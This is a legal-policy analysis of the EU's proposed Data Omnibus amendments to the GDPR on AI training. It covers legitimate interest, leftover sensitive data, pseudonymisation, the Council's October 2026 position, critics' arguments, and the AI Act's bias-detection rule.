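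## The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

The Data Omnibus would amend the GDPR, which guidelines can only interpret. The Commission proposed the Data Omnibus, which many sources call the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025 together with the AI Omnibus. The AI Omnibus became law in July 2026, but the Data Omnibus is still under negotiation. Much of it covers other subjects, such as cookie banners. Three of its changes to the GDPR matter most to companies that train AI models.

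### What the Commission proposed

A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. They would still have to show that they need the personal data and pass the balancing test, as Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains. They would also have to limit the data they use, be transparent, and give people an unconditional right to object, instead of the current conditional one.

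The second change would add an exception for sensitive data in a new Article 9(2)(k). Any large collection of web pages or posts contains such data, and a company needs a separate exception to use them, in addition to a legal ground such as legitimate interest. The new exception would cover sensitive data that remain in a training set or model even though the company has tried to keep them out. Agence Europe's *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data* confuses the exception with the legal ground when it describes the exception as making AI a "legitimate interest" in using such data.

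The third change concerns the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to an AI company. These pseudonymised records are still personal data for the hospital, but in September 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that such data are not necessarily personal for a recipient that cannot identify the patients. The Commission wanted to add this principle to the definition. It also wanted the power to specify, in implementing acts, when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

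### The Council's reversals

The member states' first compromise, in February 2026, deleted the new definition and the related article on pseudonymisation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. A second draft, dated 15 April, also rejected Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described that rejection as final, but by September Article 88c had returned in a leaked draft from the Irish presidency.

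Germany slowed the talks twice. In June it led a group of eight countries that asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (AAVIT, 2026), a statement by a Czech industry association. In late September it stopped a vote and proposed exempting certain companies, non-profits and individuals from the GDPR (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The member states' ambassadors examined a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on a 179-page text on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

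The privacy group noyb says that the Council approved the AI rule "with the support of Germany". But *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text as a whole. These accounts can both be right, because Germany's known objections to the final text concern other subjects, such as trade secrets and cookies, and in September noyb had published a German proposal to loosen the rules for AI companies.

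### What the Council kept and dropped

The fullest description of the AI provisions is Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*. The main differences from the Commission's proposal are:

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for developing and running AI | Legitimate interest, in Article 88c | Kept, as Article 88bis |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21 of the GDPR |
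| Other safeguards | Data minimisation and transparency, among others | Appropriate safeguards, with a reference to companies' general duties under Article 24 |
| Leftover sensitive data | Exception where removal is not feasible | Kept for data that are in the training set only incidentally; the company must delete what it finds or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |
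| Definition of personal data | New relative definition | Wording unchanged, but a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data |
| Who explains when pseudonymised data stop being personal | Commission, in binding acts | EDPB, in guidance |
| Reporting data breaches | Within 96 hours, only if the risk is high, through one EU portal | The same threshold and deadline, through national portals |

The Council's text gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission's. Under the Commission's Article 88c, the receptionist in the dental practice's photo could have objected without giving a reason. Under the Council's Article 88bis, she would again have to explain her situation, and the company could try to override her objection.

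Commentators disagree about whether the Council added anything to current law. noyb points out that Articles 21 and 24 would apply even if Article 88bis did not mention them, which is true for a company that relies on legitimate interest. But according to Cornelißen, the right to object would cover all AI processing, whatever the legal ground. The right does not currently cover processing based on a contract, so if a company trained on customers' data under a contract, those customers would gain the right to object. Few model makers rely on contracts in this way, especially since the Garante stopped OpenAI from relying on its contract with users.

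News reports also differ on what the Council did with the definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, writes that the Council kept the existing definition, while Rijo describes the Council's definition as relative. The definition's wording stays the same, but Article 25a brings back much of the Commission's idea. Pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If that party passed the data to someone who can identify them, it would be processing personal data. A contractor that processes data on another company's behalf would always remain under the GDPR.

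The AI company with the hospital's records could therefore train on them without a legal ground, as long as it had no realistic way to identify the patients. But it would have to be careful about publishing the model, because a patient's neighbour might recognise a distinctive case history if the model reproduced it.

The Council would also make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, though it is not yet clear how much easier. This matters for people like the blogger in Portugal, because an access request is one of the few ways to find out whether a company holds their posts.

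### Parliament's position

Negotiations on the final text can start only after Parliament adopts its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. The two members in charge of the file have over 1,500 amendments to work through. One, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, told an event in Brussels that she would accept no compromises on data protection. The other, Aura Salla of the centre-right EPP, called for "a real deregulation agenda", according to Stroebele Romero. noyb counted 248 amendments from Salla's group that it thinks would weaken privacy.

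The Council has said that the Irish presidency will lead the negotiations, but Ireland's term ends on 31 December 2026. If Parliament keeps to its timetable, Lithuania will take over before the talks begin. Even with a quick agreement, the current GDPR would stay in force well into 2027.

### Would the rule create legal certainty?

Companies already rely on legitimate interest to train models. The EDPB accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that they can, but an opinion is only guidance, and the Cologne court's judgment on Meta came from expedited proceedings. A national authority or court could still decide that training requires consent. An article in the GDPR would rule that out for every authority and court in the EU.

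Under the new article, whether a company's training is lawful would still depend on necessity and the balancing test. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary, concludes that the Commission's version "clarifies, but it does not transform". When the Council was about to drop the article in spring, IAPP noted that this could simply leave the law as it was before the Omnibus. The article would therefore add a little certainty, by confirming that a company may argue that its training meets these tests.

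In May 2026 technology and medical-device associations also complained, in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, that the EU's data, privacy and cybersecurity rules were "overlapping, fragmented, and often contradictory". One article on AI would give all authorities the same starting point, but the GDPR is already a single law for all member states, and authorities mostly differ over how to apply it to particular facts. Latvia warned in comments to the Council of the European Union that a special exception for one technology might itself lead to fragmentation.

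Latvia, Bulgaria and Estonia also object that the GDPR has so far been technology-neutral. If lawmakers write a rule for AI, they may have to write another for whatever comes next. Supporters can answer that AI training raises unusual problems, such as the difficulty of removing someone's data from a trained model. They can also point out that the EDPB has already issued a separate opinion on it, though an opinion is much easier to update than a law.

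Some supporters of reform think the Council has not gone far enough. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), written about an earlier draft, criticises the Council for moving much of the reform into recitals and EDPB guidance, which are not binding in the way a law's articles are. The criticism still applies to the October text on pseudonymisation, because companies would have to wait for the EDPB to explain what counts as good enough. The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, also considers the Commission's relative definition right in principle.

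### Who would benefit?

Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, says the package will reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness. Salla argues Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

noyb expects the reverse. It argues that most European companies have neither as much data as their American competitors nor as much capital, so the rule would mainly help firms that have collected personal data for decades. Salla seems to share part of this concern, since she wants to bring European data into trade talks with the United States so that American companies at least pay for them.

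Both sides probably overestimate the proposal's effect. Meta has trained on European posts since May 2025 under the existing law, and it can afford lawyers to defend a balancing test. A start-up would gain more from a clear rule, but it would still lack Meta's posts and computing power.

### "Digital expropriation"

noyb's main charge is that the Council's text amounts to a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Companies could use chats and posts from decades ago, and data about people who were never their customers, without asking anyone for consent. According to noyb, any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful.

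The word "automatically" is too strong if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test remains. Article 88bis refers to legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which includes that test. Rudl, who also criticizes the Council's text, calls this legal ground rather shaky, which suggests that it is not a blanket permission. A company that can rely on legitimate interest already does not need consent.

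*The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, makes a more careful version of the argument, that a special rule risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. This is plausible, because an overworked authority that reads in the GDPR that AI development can be a legitimate interest may examine less closely the interests of the people whose data is used. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by stating expressly that the article does not change the balancing test.

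noyb is also right to worry about the rule's breadth, because it covers running AI systems as well as training them. An employer that used AI to analyse its staff's messages could cite Article 88bis too. It would still have to pass the balancing test, and probably should not, but the debate about training data tends to overlook such uses.

Spain wants stricter conditions, with companies having to justify using real data and then anonymise it. This would improve protection for people named in posts, but if the anonymisation had to meet the GDPR's standard, a company would hardly need a legal ground to train on the data afterwards.

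### The view of the EDPB and the EDPS

The data-protection authorities were less hostile to the AI rule than noyb. In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS supported Article 88c provided that it came with safeguards, Agence Europe (2026) reported. They also asked for a clearer scope on leftover sensitive data, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides. The Council partly meets this request by insisting that such data be incidental and be deleted, but its retreat from the unconditional right to object weakens the safeguards.

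They firmly opposed the new definition of personal data, writing that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal, since this would determine where data-protection law applies. The Council accepted both objections.

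Supporters of the Commission's definition reply that it only restates what the Court of Justice had already held. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, disagrees and says the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". noyb (2025) also argues that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data as the 1995 directive defined them, so lawmakers cannot adopt a narrower definition. This argument is stronger against wording that goes beyond the Court's case law than against the relative view itself, because the Court interprets the Charter and has accepted that view.

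### What would change for one provider

Suppose a social network wants to train a language model on ten years of its adult users' public posts, and the Council's text has become law. Most of the questions the Cologne court asked about Meta would remain:

| Question today | Under the Council's text |
|---|---|
| Is developing a model a legitimate interest? | The law would confirm that it can be |
| Does the company need real posts? | Still examined |
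| Do users' interests outweigh the company's? | Still examined, including what users could expect and whether children appear in the posts |
| Can people object? | Yes, on the same terms as now |
| Does sensitive data in the posts make the training unlawful? | Not if the data are incidental and the company follows the rules on deletion and outputs |
| Does the finished model contain personal data? | Still examined |
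| Does the Digital Markets Act require consent to combine data from several services? | Still open, because it is a separate law |

The first question would be settled, but it was the easiest one in the Meta case too.

The network might also cite the article in the balancing test, arguing that people must expect AI training once the GDPR mentions it. That would be a weak argument for a post from 2018, when its author had no reason to think of language models.

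The largest change concerns sensitive data. A social network could train AI on its users' posts, even if one of them was a woman's post about her brother's depression, as long as it had not set out to collect health data. It would have to delete the woman's post if it found it. The network would no longer need the Cologne court's tentative theory that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies only once the brother asks for the data to be removed. An opponent could also no longer argue that one such post brings the whole dataset under the prohibition.

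The proposal would replace the old dispute with new ones. A social network that trains a model on ten years of posts knows for certain that many of them mention illnesses, so an opponent could argue that the health data is not incidental. The better reading is probably that "incidental" refers to what the company is trying to collect. On that reading, general posts would qualify, but posts from a support group for people with depression would not. Authorities would also have to decide when deletion is technically impossible, for instance whether a company must pay for a new training run to remove a post from a finished model.

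Article 25a would help the network very little. Even if the network replaced every user name with a code before handing the posts to another developer, anyone could paste a sentence into a search engine and find the author. Pseudonymisation works much better for hospital records than for text that is still online.

The new rules would not normally make earlier training lawful. In its inquiry into how X trained Grok in 2024, the DPC would still apply the GDPR as it stood then.

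### Using sensitive data to detect bias

The exception for leftover data would not let a company collect sensitive data on purpose. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the AI Omnibus added, already allows deliberate collection for detecting and correcting bias, regardless of what happens to the Data Omnibus.

Article 4a applies to general-purpose models because the AI Omnibus extended the rule beyond high-risk systems. The maker of a language model can therefore rely on the article even if nobody has built a high-risk product on the model.

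The Commission's proposal lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EDPB and EDPS supported the wider scope, because systems outside the high-risk list can also discriminate, but they asked lawmakers to keep strict necessity. They also wanted to limit the rule for these other systems and models to cases where bias could cause sufficiently serious harm. The law firm Legance (2026) reported in May that Parliament and the Council had agreed to keep strict necessity.

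Strict necessity will often be hard to show for a chatbot. A tester can check whether it writes worse references for people with Turkish names by inventing a hundred applicants and changing only the names, without using data on any real person's ethnic origin. A company has a better case if it wants to know whether a model understands people with a speech impairment, since artificial recordings may not capture how they speak. It would then need real recordings, which reveal information about the speakers' health.

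| | Bias rule, Article 4a of the AI Act | Leftover-data exception, Data Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Proposal |
| How the sensitive data get there | The company uses them deliberately | They remain despite the company's efforts |
| Purpose | Detecting and correcting bias | Developing and running AI in general |
| What happens to the data | Deletion once the bias is corrected | Deletion when found, or protection if deletion is impossible |

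The AI Act's bias rule relies on the GDPR. According to the EDPB and EDPS, it is a case of substantial public interest, one of the GDPR's existing exceptions for sensitive data, so all the GDPR's other conditions still apply. They also consider data-protection authorities primarily responsible for supervising the use of such data. If the maker of a language model kept its speech recordings after the test and trained its next model on them, it would have to answer to its data-protection authority, and it could not defend itself by saying the recordings were left over from the test.
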